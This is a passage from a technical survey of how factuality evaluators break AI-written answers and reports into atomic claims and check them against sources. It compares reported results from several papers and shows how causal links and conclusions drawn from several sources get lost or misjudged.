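Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose answers in which SAFE's facts had many faults. Two annotators then reviewed each of 1,168 facts from these answers. They completed the incomplete facts and added missing ones, which produced two sets of human-written reference facts per answer. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge each extractor's output.

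| Extractor | Incomplete facts | Missing facts per answer | Human-written facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 41.7% | 1.46 | 72.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

SAFE's share of incomplete facts is more than four times the 12.68% from the first study. The increase comes from using answers on which SAFE did badly and from replacing the human annotators with a model that applies the definitions differently. These percentages can help compare extractors on difficult answers, but the first study is a better guide to how often SAFE fails on ordinary ones.

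VeriFact's lead also needs qualification. VeriFact uses GPT-4o as one of its fault detectors, and GPT-4o then judged the results with the same prompts. This overlap seems to matter little, because a version without GPT-4o among the detectors still had only 26.3% incomplete facts and the same number of missing ones. The difference in underlying models may matter more. Liu and colleagues ran the four competing extractors on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from early 2023, while VeriFact's repair stage used much stronger models, so the comparison cannot show how the older prompts would perform with the stronger models.

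The coverage column is biased against splitting, even when the splitting is harmless. GPT-4o's instructions ruled out combining extracted facts, so it counted a human-written fact as covered only if a single extracted fact supported it. If an annotator wrote "Plant B cost 30% more because of the marsh" and an extractor captured the same information in two facts, the extractor received no credit. This rule is reasonable when the aim is to preserve relations.

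VERIFY missed the fewest relations because it splits less finely. Liu and colleagues give its average as 15.8 facts per answer in one place and 18.5 in another, compared with 24.2 for FActScore and 32.3 for VeriFact. An extractor that splits the sentence about the marsh into one fact about the cost and another about the site loses the word "because", which it would keep if it left the sentence whole. Longer facts also do well on the measure itself, since they cover more of the answer's words and leave fewer stretches to examine.

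Rewriting the split facts can also lose relations. SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt but missed more relations than FActScore did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to SAFE's decontextualisation step, which they say fails to preserve the original meaning. Some of the difference may again be due to the measure, because a rewritten fact shares fewer exact words with the answer.

Coarse splitting, however, makes errors harder to locate. Longer facts can still be incomplete, as VERIFY's 43.4% shows. Giving the model the whole answer isn't enough either, since Factcheck-GPT does this and missed the most relations. Liu and colleagues suggest that extracting everything in one pass is too difficult for a model.

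### How incomplete facts affect verdicts

Liu and colleagues checked the incomplete facts before and after the annotators repaired them. The label changed for 24.9% of the repaired facts, and the number supported fell sharply while the number contradicted rose. A score based on incomplete facts is therefore likely to make a model look more accurate than it is.

The direction of the change is hard to predict. Removing a condition makes a claim stronger, so the claim should be harder to support. For example, "gold could lose half its value" is a stronger claim than "gold could lose half its value if nobody wanted jewellery". The John Smith example in the previous section fits this pattern, because leaving out the podcast context could lead a checker to reject a correct statement.

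But removing context can also make a claim vaguer, and vague claims are easy to support. Almost any page about the Intel i7 4770k would confirm that it is "an older processor", even if the answer had compared it with the wrong model. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that wrongly accepted facts are the more common problem. Some of the changes may instead have occurred because the repaired facts are more specific, so a search is less likely to find a page that confirms every detail. That could explain why facts moved from "supported" to "undecided", but it explains the rise in contradictions less well.

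If 12.68% of facts are incomplete and repairing them would change the label of a quarter of them, about 3% of all facts have a label that depends on the missing context. Repairing them would then shift the overall score by at most about three percentage points. This rough estimate is uncertain because the one-quarter figure comes from answers chosen for their faults.

Three percentage points can still matter when models have similar scores. In Liu and colleagues' ranking of 12 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-32B have factual precision between 82.8% and 83.3%. Their order could change if one model's style produces more incomplete facts than another's.

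### Filters for unverifiable content

Some designers deliberately remove statements for which no evidence exists, such as the advice, fiction and opinions in long answers. FActScore and SAFE extract these as facts. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", for example. When a verifier finds no evidence for such statements, they count against the text as if they were errors.

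Song and colleagues' metric, VeriScore, extracts claims and filters out unverifiable ones in the same step. The model receives one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it for context. It returns the verifiable claims in that sentence or reports that there are none. Song and colleagues define a claim as a single event or state with its modifiers. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version of the metric, adds that a claim should be verifiable against reliable external sources, such as Wikipedia.

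The filter responds sensibly to different kinds of text. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from GPT-4's creative writing and 2.31 per sentence from its continuations of non-fiction books. Song and colleagues also asked three annotators whether VeriScore's or SAFE's list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content, and the annotators chose VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. Researchers still use the metric with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses it with GPT-5 as the main measure of factuality.

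Claimify, the extraction method introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, filters sentences in two stages before splitting them. The first stage, Selection, decides whether a sentence contains verifiable content. If only part of the sentence is verifiable, the model rewrites it to keep only that part.

In the next stage, Disambiguation, the model identifies sentences with more than one possible meaning. It tries to settle the meaning from the user's question and the surrounding text, checking whether a group of readers would probably agree on it. If it can't resolve every ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear and checkable. Claimify then splits the sentences that pass both stages.

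Claimify's developers measured how much information each extraction method loses, using 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and running every method on the same version of GPT-4o. A model divided each sentence into small pieces of information, called elements, labeled each element as verifiable or unverifiable, and checked whether the extracted claims covered it.

| Method | Verifiable elements kept | Unverifiable elements left out |
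|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |

VeriScore's strict filter removes almost all unverifiable content, but it also removes nearly half of the verifiable content. It extracted no claims from about a third of the sentences that human annotators had classified as factual. Claimify kept about as much verifiable content as SAFE and removed far more of the unverifiable content.

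Claimify could drop many inferred conclusions and still score well on this test, because the model that prepared the elements also labeled which ones were verifiable. If that model labeled a writer's conclusion as interpretation, an extractor got credit for dropping it.

### What the filters do with a writer's conclusion

VeriScore has no special rule for conclusions, so how it splits one depends largely on whether the extractor treats it as one event or several. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Splitting this into the victory and the reputation would lose the link between them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't settle how to split the sentence, because the sentence could describe a single state or an event and two states.

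If VeriScore keeps such a claim whole, the verifier checks the relation but may not find support for it. For example, VeriScore extracted the claim that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape". Song and colleagues point out that a checker might have to infer a claim like this from a large body of documents, which search snippets do not provide. VeriScore combines "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label, so a sound conclusion that no page states directly lowers the score as much as a made-up one does.

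The same would probably happen to the 30% figure for the two plants. It describes a definite state and includes a number, so the filter is unlikely to remove it, but the verifier would still need both costs to check it.

Claimify has a rule that applies to conclusions. Its Disambiguation stage tries to separate factual claims from "unverifiable interpretations" that the writer has added. The developers' example is a sentence in which John emphasises the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The point about mentorship could be John's, which would make it a claim about what he said that a checker can verify, or it could be the writer's commentary.

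A similar sentence about the factories might be "The auditor compared the costs of the two plants, showing that marshland is expensive to build on." If the model attributes the conclusion about marshland to the writer, it removes that conclusion. If it can't determine who drew the conclusion, it discards the whole sentence, and the verifier never checks whether the auditor made the comparison.

The filter runs before the search for evidence, so it classifies claims as checkable or not from their wording and context. "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A" would probably pass, because nothing in its wording suggests an interpretation. "The higher cost of plant B reflects its marshy site" is more likely to be removed, even if a construction report and a soil survey together establish it. The filter can therefore remove the sentences an evaluator needs to check whether a model draws sound conclusions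 from its sources.

The harm from wrongly removing a claim also depends on the subject. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) decided against a strict filter for answers to veterinary questions, arguing that unverifiable claims are fairly rare in these answers and that discarding a checkable one is too risky. Their method keeps every claim and gives more weight to those that could harm an animal if wrong.

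### An audit that found few faults

Kartáč and colleagues also provide the best evidence that splitting can work well. Six language models answered 67 veterinary questions and cited excerpts from research articles. Gemini 3 Flash split segments of the answers into claims, and the researchers examined how it had split 120 randomly chosen segments, most about one sentence long.

They found problems in 11 of the 120 segments (9%) and considered most of them minor. Five slightly changed the meaning, three contained claims that needed further splitting, two left a reference unresolved, and one produced uninformative claims. They reported no omissions or invented content. Correcting the 11 segments by hand changed their scores by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments.

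Several of Kartáč and colleagues' examples would nevertheless count as missing or incomplete facts by Liu and colleagues' definitions. One answer recommends the drug ponazuril as a credible option "because" of two properties. The decomposer extracted the recommendation and both properties but dropped the causal link. Another answer describes dogs that recovered quickly without antimicrobials, "underscoring" that supportive care is enough in most cases. The decomposer kept the observations and the conclusion, but not the claim that the observations support the conclusion. Kartáč and colleagues classify both as small changes of meaning rather than omissions.

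A third example shows how splitting a joint claim can create false ones. The original sentence links a higher risk of early death to the combination of advanced age and a structural brain lesion. The decomposer extracted that claim, but also added that advanced age signifies a higher risk and that a brain lesion does too. Neither follows from the sentence. If the sources discuss only the combination, the verifier could reject both added claims, even though the text never made them.

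The segment with uninformative claims recommends a continuous or prolonged infusion of certain antibiotics for dogs with sepsis when the usual dosing makes it difficult to reach the target drug levels. Two of the extracted claims recommend the infusions without this condition, which appears only in a separate claim. Kartáč and colleagues criticise other claims from this segment but not these two, which Liu and colleagues would probably classify as incomplete. Some of the 109 segments that passed the audit may contain similar cases.

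The two studies' results therefore differ partly because their definitions differ. The type of text also matters, since Liu and colleagues examined relations across whole answers, while a one-sentence segment has fewer relations to lose. A newer model may also help. The veterinary prompt contains little more than a request for standalone, independently verifiable facts, so elaborate instructions do not explain the low error rate. But Gemini 3 Flash also receives the earlier text under the same heading, which helps it resolve references.

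### Stated relations and conclusions from several sources

These studies compare the extracted facts with the original text. Liu and colleagues' annotators could see that "because" had disappeared, but they didn't record whether the writer took the causal link from one source or inferred it from several. In Kartáč and colleagues' study, answers could draw on up to ten articles and the verifier received all the excerpts cited for a segment, but the audit didn't separate claims that needed several excerpts from claims that needed one.

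The count of missing facts would exclude some inferential claims that the extractor missed. If SAFE failed to extract "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A", the annotators would not have recorded a missing fact, because the sentence is neither temporal nor causal. In the comparison of extractors, the same omission could lower the coverage figure, but that figure doesn't separate it from other kinds of omission.

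The average of 1.24 missing facts per answer is therefore not an estimate of how many inferential claims are lost in splitting. Numerical conclusions may survive more often than other relations because they are usually complete statements on their own. Causal conclusions are probably at greater risk because a single connecting word often expresses the inference, and the facts on either side look complete without it.

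## Putting context and relations back into split claims

Restoring lost context can fix a split fact, as when VeriFact adds a missing condition, but the verifier then has to confirm every added detail as well. If it rejects the longer claim, the verdict doesn't show whether the original fact was wrong or only the addition.

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) use a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, to illustrate the problem. According to one sentence, she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, which is not true of her. The table shows the claim with three amounts of context.

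| Version of the claim | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ann Jansson won a medal at the championships | A page about another Ann Jansson could confirm it |
| Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the championships | The evidence has to show that the medallist is the footballer |
| Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer and Hammarby IF player whose date of birth is 6 May 1957, won a medal at the championships | The evidence also has to confirm her birth date and club, which few pages mention |

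The shortest version is ambiguous and the longest is no longer atomic. Gunjal and Durrett recommend the middle one.

### Adding as little context as possible

A "molecular fact", in Gunjal and Durrett's terms, meets two criteria. Decontextuality means that the rewritten fact, read alone, has the same meaning as the original fact had in the response. Minimality decides between rewrites that pass this test. If M is the set of those rewrites and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support rewrite m, the best choice is

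m* = the m in M for which |E(m)| is largest

For example, calling Jason Martin a "rugby player" is better than calling him a former North Queensland Cowboys player, because more documents about him will confirm the sport than the club.

The method approximates the criteria with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, because nobody can count every supporting document. The first prompt instructs the model to identify the claim's main subject and judge whether several people or things share that name. If so, the model picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. For example, it might pick profession for Charles Osgood and no detail for Julius Robert Oppenheimer. The second prompt instructs the model to add the detail to the claim, using the original response as context. The procedure assumes that a claim contains only one ambiguous name, and it depends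 on the model having information about the other people who share it.

Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often added context hides a correct fact. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, extracted atomic facts with FActScore's method, and rewrote them with either SAFE's prompt or a looser one. Whenever a rewritten fact contained a second atomic fact, they had a language model write an article that supported everything in the answer except that second fact.

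In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. The matching article would give the release year without mentioning that the album was a compilation. If a verifier accepts the original claim but rejects the longer one, the added context caused the rejection.

This happened for 3.9% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the looser one. Gunjal and Durrett reviewed these cases and judged that the rewrite did contain too much in 43.8% and 72.5% of them, which is about 1.7% and 9.7% of all claims, or roughly 6% on average. At that rate, an answer with 15 facts would have about a 60% chance of at least one such error, if the errors are independent. Real documents would probably cause fewer errors, because the articles in this test were written to expose the problem.

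The test did not include the two-prompt method itself. Gunjal and Durrett evaluated the method on biographies of people who share a name, and report that it balanced accuracy and brevity better than other ways of rewriting.

The two-prompt method covers less than the definition of decontextuality behind it. Under that definition, the claim "Plant B would have cost $45m" must include the condition "on dry ground". The method would probably leave the condition out, because its first prompt is for finding ambiguous names and "Plant B" is not ambiguous.

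### Showing the verifier both versions

In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) show how rewriting can spread one error to several claims. Their example is an invented biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting alone produces three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential as a director. Only the second is false. Rewriting adds the 1930s to the other two, so all three are false.

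Rewriting a sentence before splitting it can instead raise the score by repeating true facts. The rewritten sentence introduces Tarantino as an American filmmaker, and the decomposer extracts that as a fact. If this happens for several sentences, the same fact counts several times.

DnDScore, the checker that Wanner and colleagues propose, gives the verifier a reference document, the rewritten fact as context, and the atomic fact as the statement to judge. A mistake in the rewrite then does less harm. In one example, the atomic fact is that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, and the rewrite wrongly gives him another wrestler's legal name. The verifier rejected the rewrite on its own, but accepted the atomic fact when the rewrite served only as context.

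The researchers tested DnDScore on FActScore's biographies, written by 12 language models. A single call to GPT-4o mini produced each atomic fact and its rewritten form, and a 7-billion-parameter model was the verifier.

| What the verifier judged | Context shown | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | None | 35.9% |
| Rewritten fact | None | 47.7% |
| Atomic fact | Rewritten fact | 51.6% |

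Adding the context changed 17% of the verdicts on atomic facts, almost always from false to true. Missing names explain part of this. "She has appeared in several television series" was judged false on its own, but true once the context identified "she" as Susan Sarandon.

Wanner and colleagues report how often verdicts changed but not how often the change was correct, so we can't tell from these results whether the new verdicts are more accurate. The verifier may also have treated the context as evidence. The prompt introduces the rewritten fact with "Given the following context", which a small model could interpret as meaning that the fact is true.

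Another of their results makes this more plausible. When they rewrote sentences before splitting them, the facts scored 44.6% alone and 61.5% with the rewritten sentence as context. Most of those facts would already have named their subjects, so missing names probably explain little of the 17-point rise.

### Naming the relations before extracting claims

Both methods so far rewrite or supplement facts that a decomposer has already extracted. If it has dropped a "because", neither has a step that looks for it. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, intervene earlier. Their decomposer works through four steps for each sentence, all in one model call:

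1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and keeps that part.
2. It rewrites that part to stand alone, using the user's question and up to two sentences on either side.
3. It lists the relations needed to preserve the meaning, such as cause, time, comparison, attribution or negation.
4. It extracts short claims that preserve those relations.

For the sentence "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A because it stands on marshland", the third step should list a comparison and a cause, and the fourth should include a claim that the marshland raised the cost.

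The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow these steps, first on about 13,700 examples from a much larger model and then with reinforcement learning. The rewards were for correct formatting, claims that led the verifier to the right verdict, and meeting a quality checklist. Under the checklist, each claim must state relations explicitly and include all necessary qualifiers, but still contain only one verifiable proposition, even when the claim is causal.

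The trained model averaged 71.75% macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts) across six test settings. Llama models of the same size scored 69.8% with VeriScore's prompt and 65.5% with FActScore's. The tests used biographies checked against Wikipedia and longer answers checked against Google results.

The third step may have contributed little to this gain. Without any training, the four-step prompt scored about 69.2%, slightly below VeriScore's prompt, which has no such step. The comparison isn't entirely even, because VeriScore's prompt included worked examples and the four-step prompt did not. Magomere and colleagues also report that human evaluators rated the trained model's claims highly. But the F1 scores measure whether the final verdicts are right, and the verdicts on a biography can be right even if the decomposer drops every causal link.

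### Checking the parts against the whole claim

Each part of a claim may pass a separate check even when the sources don't support the whole claim. Suppose the claim is that plant B flooded in May 2020. One document reports that plant B flooded in 2018, and another that plant A flooded in May 2020. A checker that looks up the place, the event and the date separately will find a match for each.

Dey and Collomosse (2026) call this "patchwork aggregation" in *The Warrant Gap*. Their method, SIFT, splits a claim into the parts that answer who, what, when, where, why and how. For each part the claim contains, a language model copies out passages that support or contradict it, and the program combines the results into a verdict.

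SIFT then runs a second check, called claim-conditioned re-scoring. The model searches the evidence again for a passage that supports or contradicts the whole claim. A supporting passage can turn a rejection into an acceptance, and a contradicting passage can do the reverse. If the model finds neither, the first verdict stands.

Dey and Collomosse tested this with three small language models on four datasets. FEVER and SciFact provide one piece of evidence per claim, while 5PILS and DP provide several retrieved documents. To check whether the six questions caused any loss of accuracy, they repeated the test with atomic facts. In that version, re-scoring means judging each atomic fact again with the full claim as context, much as DnDScore does. The table gives accuracy for each dataset, averaged over the three models.

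| Method | FEVER | SciFact | 5PILS | DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2% | 71.1% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Six questions | 64.9% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 53.1% |
| Six questions, re-scored | 79.3% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 57.8% |
| Atomic facts | 89.5% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 60.5% |
| Atomic facts, re-scored | 89.9% | 79.9% | 71.9% | 61.1% |

Splitting by the six questions reduced accuracy the most, by 27.6 points for one model on FEVER. Re-scoring recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The largest loss from atomic splitting was 7.4 points, so Dey and Collomosse blame the rigid set of questions rather than splitting itself. An atomic decomposer can leave a short claim whole if it contains only one fact.

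Re-scoring helped atomic facts less, raising accuracy by two points on average, mainly on SciFact. Dey and Collomosse also used a separate model to measure the share of "supported" verdicts that cited evidence entailing the claim. That share fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by about five points on average. As in the DnDScore test, the verifier accepted more claims when it saw more context, and here some of the additional acceptances seem to lack proper evidence.

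Atomic splitting also did slightly worse than no splitting on 5PILS and DP, the two datasets with several documents per claim. We would expect this if splitting makes evidence harder to combine, but the gaps are only two or three points, and the paper is unclear about whether the split and unsplit results come from exactly the same examples.

### A rule that counts "because" as a fault

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) enforces atomicity instead of relaxing it. It analyses the grammar of each extracted claim and flags three patterns: two full clauses joined by a word such as "and", a relative clause with its own subject, and an adverbial clause, which explains when, why or under what condition something happens. The rule should therefore flag clauses that begin with "because" or "if".

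CREDENCE's prompt instructs the decomposer to turn "A because B" into A and B, so it would break up most "because" statements. Tran and colleagues give the example of a website outage caused by a database crash at 09:18. The system's ideal output is one claim about the crash and another about the outage.

This output gets perfect scores on two of the system's quality measures because no claim breaks the atomicity rule and every name, date and number from the sentence appears somewhere in the list. Tran and colleagues point out that the claim about the outage no longer includes a time, but don't discuss the missing cause.

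It is less certain how claims with "if" are handled, because the paper has no example and the prompt does not list "if" among the words that require a split. The grammar rule should still flag the claim. An automatic repair step then splits claims that match certain patterns, and if a fault remains, a language model tries once to fix it. Either step might separate the condition from the rest of the claim.

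Splitting an "if" statement can do more harm than splitting a "because" statement. "If plant B stood on dry ground, it would have cost $45m" could become "Plant B stood on dry ground", which is false according to the report. Both halves of a "because" statement are at least presented as true in the original text.

The loss follows from the definition of atomicity, not from poor grammatical analysis. When Tran and colleagues reviewed 200 outputs by hand, 94% of the claims the grammar rule flagged were violations by their own standard. Whether a claim breaks the rule also depends on its wording. "Plant B cost more because it stands on marshland" breaks it, while "The marshland raised plant B's cost" makes the same causal claim without breaking it.

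One of the benchmarks has a similar bias. Its sentences join statements with "and", "but", "because" or "so", and 72% of the sentences in the 100-sentence version contain "because". The reference answers split the sentences at these words, so preserving the causal link doesn't improve a decomposer's score. Tran and colleagues warn that this benchmark follows the same logic as their repair rule, and they rely on two other benchmarks for general conclusions.

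The rule can also penalize added context. In one test, a language model repairing a list of claims added "which was tested on 3,200 volunteers" to a claim about a vaccine. The detail identifies the vaccine, but the system counted the relative clause as a new fault.

CREDENCE nevertheless produced more accurate verdicts than no splitting on all five fact-checking datasets that Tran and colleagues tried, with gains ranging from 0.2 points on FEVER to 25.8 on SciFact. Tran and colleagues don't report separate results for sentences with "because" or "if", so accuracy on those sentences could have fallen despite the overall gains. They also mention a setting for splitting at "because", which suggests that users can turn off that kind of splitting.

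### Which relations would survive

None of the five papers counts how many stated relations are preserved, and none separates claims that need several sources from claims that need one, so the table is based on how each method works, not on test results. It covers a causal link within one sentence, a link between separate sentences, and a conclusion from several sources, such as the 30% difference in cost between the two plants.

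| Method | Link within one sentence | Link between sentences | Conclusion from several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Facts | Not restored if splitting dropped it | Not restored | Kept if extracted, but checked one document at a time |
| DnDScore | Visible as context, but checked only if it is also an atomic fact | Visible only if the rewrite includes it | Kept if extracted, but checked against one article |
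| Four-step decomposer | Kept by design | Kept if it is stated nearby | Probably kept as a comparison |
| SIFT | Checked as part of the whole claim | Checked only if the input claim includes it | Can be accepted, but re-scoring is unlikely to rescue it |
| CREDENCE | Removed if it joins two clauses | Not considered, because the input is one sentence | Kept if it is a single clause |

Links between sentences are the hardest to preserve. The four-step decomposer takes in two sentences on either side, but it uses them to resolve references. If a report contains "Plant B stands on marshland. This made it 30% more expensive than plant A", the decomposer has to resolve "this", which should preserve the cause. If the second sentence were only "It cost 30% more than plant A", a reader might still infer the cause, but the decomposer would have no reference to the cause to resolve.

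The minimality criterion in Gunjal and Durrett's definition does not work for claims inferred from several sources. It favours the wording that the most documents fully support, but no single document supports an inferential claim in any wording, so every version scores zero and the criterion does not distinguish between them.

SIFT comes closest to allowing joint support, because Dey and Collomosse accept a set of passages as sufficient evidence if together they entail the claim. SIFT's first verdict can draw on several documents. But if that verdict is wrong, re-scoring can correct it only by finding a single passage that supports the whole claim, and no passage does that for the 30% figure.

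Dey and Collomosse also add an optional final check, mainly for verdicts that SIFT has labelled as fragile, for instance because the support is pieced together. The check looks for three consecutive sentences that support the claim. If it finds only weak support, it overturns an acceptance, unless the combined passages score very highly for entailment. It can also turn some rejections into acceptances.

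In one test on 5PILS, the final check changed 125 verdicts, correcting 74 and making 51 wrong. Dey and Collomosse don't report how many of the 51 were sound inferences. A correct calculation from two documents looks like a false claim pieced together from them, because in both cases each document covers only part of the claim. To tell them apart, the entailment model would have to divide 52 by 40.

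## How much evidence the check sees for each claim

Even if the decomposer keeps "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A" as an atomic fact and the report cites both sources for it, the check can still fail because many evaluators never give the verifier both sources at once.

Evaluators of research reports and cited answers mostly follow one of four designs:

| Design | What happens to the 30% conclusion |
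|---|---|
| Judge each cited source separately and average the results | The verifier sees one cost at a time |
| Score the claim by its best single source | The better of two incomplete matches decides |
| Pool all the cited sources | The verifier sees both costs if the conclusion cites both sources |
| Recover sources cited elsewhere in the report | The verifier can see both costs even if the conclusion has no citation |

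### Judging each source separately

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* presents DeepResearch-ReportEval, an evaluator for the long reports that AI systems write after searching the web. It pairs every claim with each source the claim cites. A language model scores each pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support or −1 for no support. The average support score is the mean score over all pairs in the report, and the strong support rate is the share of pairs that score 1.

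Each source contains half of what the 30% conclusion needs, so a judge could reasonably rate both "partial". The conclusion then adds two scores of 0, the midpoint of the scale, so it averages 0 and has no strongly supported pair. The table shows the effect on a report in which each cost cites its own source.

| Report | Pair scores | Average support | Strong support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs, no conclusion | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
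| Both costs and "30% more", citing both sources | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both costs and "50% more", citing both sources | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both costs and "30% more", with no citation | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 100% |

A writer who draws the correct conclusion and cites it properly loses half the score, and could recover it by deleting the conclusion or just its citations. A wrong conclusion would lose no more than the correct one. The conclusion also counts twice as much as either cost because it forms two pairs. If the judge chose "no support" instead of "partial", the average would fall to 0.

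Partial ratings are common. The average support score equals the share of fully supported pairs minus the share of unsupported ones, so the share of partial ratings can be calculated from the published scores. That share is about 36% for Gemini's reports, 30% for Perplexity's, 17% for Qwen's and 7% for OpenAI's. By the same calculation, Gemini had the lowest share of unsupported pairs (9%), yet it came last on strong support. Its partial pairs may include both claims that two sources support jointly and claims that go beyond their sources, because the label doesn't distinguish between them.

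The developers adjusted the judge's prompts until its scores came close to those of three human experts on 120 reports. For factuality, the average gap was 0.29 on a scale two points wide. But the experts followed predefined scoring guidelines, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show whether scoring sources separately is the right rule.

### Scoring a claim by its best single source

MiniCheck uses the highest score from any one source instead of the average, so citing a redundant or weaker source carries no penalty. This doesn't help a claim that no single document supports.

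Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a best-source score to filter answers from multi-hop systems. In these systems, the results of one search shape the next, and the evidence often ends up spread over several documents. For a question x, a claim c and a set of retrieved documents D, the score is

R(c) = the largest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) for any document d in D

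Here sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and negative values count as zero. The filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. Rehman and Yeh set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses answers whose claims are already labeled. With a 95% target, the threshold should leave at least 95% of new answers free of unsupported claims.

The labels come from a separate verifier, a language model that receives the question, a reference answer, the retrieved evidence and the claim. The verifier can combine documents, but it is used only during calibration and evaluation. For a new question, the system uses only the similarity score to choose which claims to keep.

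The filter can therefore delete a joint conclusion that the verifier would accept. Suppose both sources have a similarity of 0.8 to the question. "Plant A cost $40m" might match source 1 at 0.9 and score 0.72, while the 30% conclusion matches the closer of its two sources at 0.7 and scores 0.56. A threshold of 0.6 would delete the conclusion, even though the two sources together support it. A high score also doesn't prove support, because "50% more" would match the sources about as well as "30% more".

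Rehman and Yeh tested two language models on three sets of 60 questions. At the 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claim, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the filter kept 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims, and an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported. In the worst case, only 9.7% of answers had any claims left. The published ranges imply that 29% to 43% of those answers still contained an unsupported claim.

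These totals combine claims that need one document with claims that need several, so they can't show whether the filter works less well for the second group. They do suggest that similarity to one document is a poor guide to whether either kind of claim is supported.

### Pooling the cited sources

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, study how well AI systems revise research reports after feedback. To measure factuality, they extract each claim with all the web addresses it cites and give the content of those pages to one judge, which returns a single verdict on the claim however many sources it cites. Their prompt describes the material as coming from "one or multiple webpages", so the judge can compare a cost on one page with a cost on another.

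A premise can still be lost before it reaches the judge. To save money, a smaller model first summarises each page to about a fifth of its length. It is given the claims and has to keep anything that could support, contradict or give context to them. "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A" names both plants, so the summaries should keep both costs. But a conclusion such as "The company's newest plant was also its most expensive" names neither, so a model summarising the page about plant A may omit the cost as irrelevant.

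Pooling also depends on the writer citing every source. Chen and colleagues report citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that are supported, and claim groundedness, the share of all claims that are supported. For OpenAI's system on one set of questions, these were 63.6% and 28.8%, which implies that more than half of the extracted claims had no citation.

Writers often leave citations off conclusions because they have just cited the sources for the premises. An uncited conclusion doesn't affect citation faithfulness, but it lowers groundedness even if the previous two sentences cite all the sources that support it.

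### Recovering sources from elsewhere in the report

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level research reports, trace uncited claims back to earlier citations. A language model first sorts the claims into six types:

| Type | Description | Checked against sources? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Depends on a cited sentence in the same paragraph | Yes |
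| C | Depends on a cited sentence in an earlier paragraph | Yes |
| D–F | Structural, internal to the report or otherwise unverifiable | No |

For each sentence sᵢ, the model then identifies R(sᵢ), the set of earlier sentences on which its meaning depends. If C(s) is the set of citations attached to a sentence s, the candidate evidence is

V(sᵢ) = C(sᵢ) together with C(sₖ) for every sentence sₖ in R(sᵢ)

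Suppose a report gives the two costs in separate sentences, each with its own citation, and then states the 30% conclusion without a citation. R should contain both earlier sentences, so V contains both sources.

Han and colleagues argue that tracing mistakes do little harm, because a recovered citation is only a candidate and the claim must still pass verification. This is true when the model adds an irrelevant source. But if the model traces the conclusion only to the sentence about plant B, the verifier doesn't receive plant A's cost and should reject the claim, even though it is correct.

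Even when both citations are recovered, the verifier also has to read them together. To reduce costs, Han and colleagues group up to 20 claims that share a web address and give the verifier only the relevant passages. This costs less than a tenth as much as checking each claim individually against full pages, with the same F1 of 87.25%. But if a group contains passages from only the shared page, a conclusion that rests on two pages is again judged against one source at a time.

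Whether the program checks a writer's own conclusion against a source depends on the type the classifier assigns to it. In Han and colleagues' example of type C, a report states, with a citation, that certain solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. A later paragraph adds that the higher efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms. This looks like the writer's inference, but the program checks it against the source on laboratory efficiency, which may not mention land. If the classifier had labeled the sentence internal to the report, the program would not have checked it against any source.

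The 30% conclusion is uncertain, and the classifier makes a fair number of mistakes. In the configuration Han and colleagues chose, its F1 was 79.0% for separating verifiable claims from the rest and 67.5% for distinguishing all six types.

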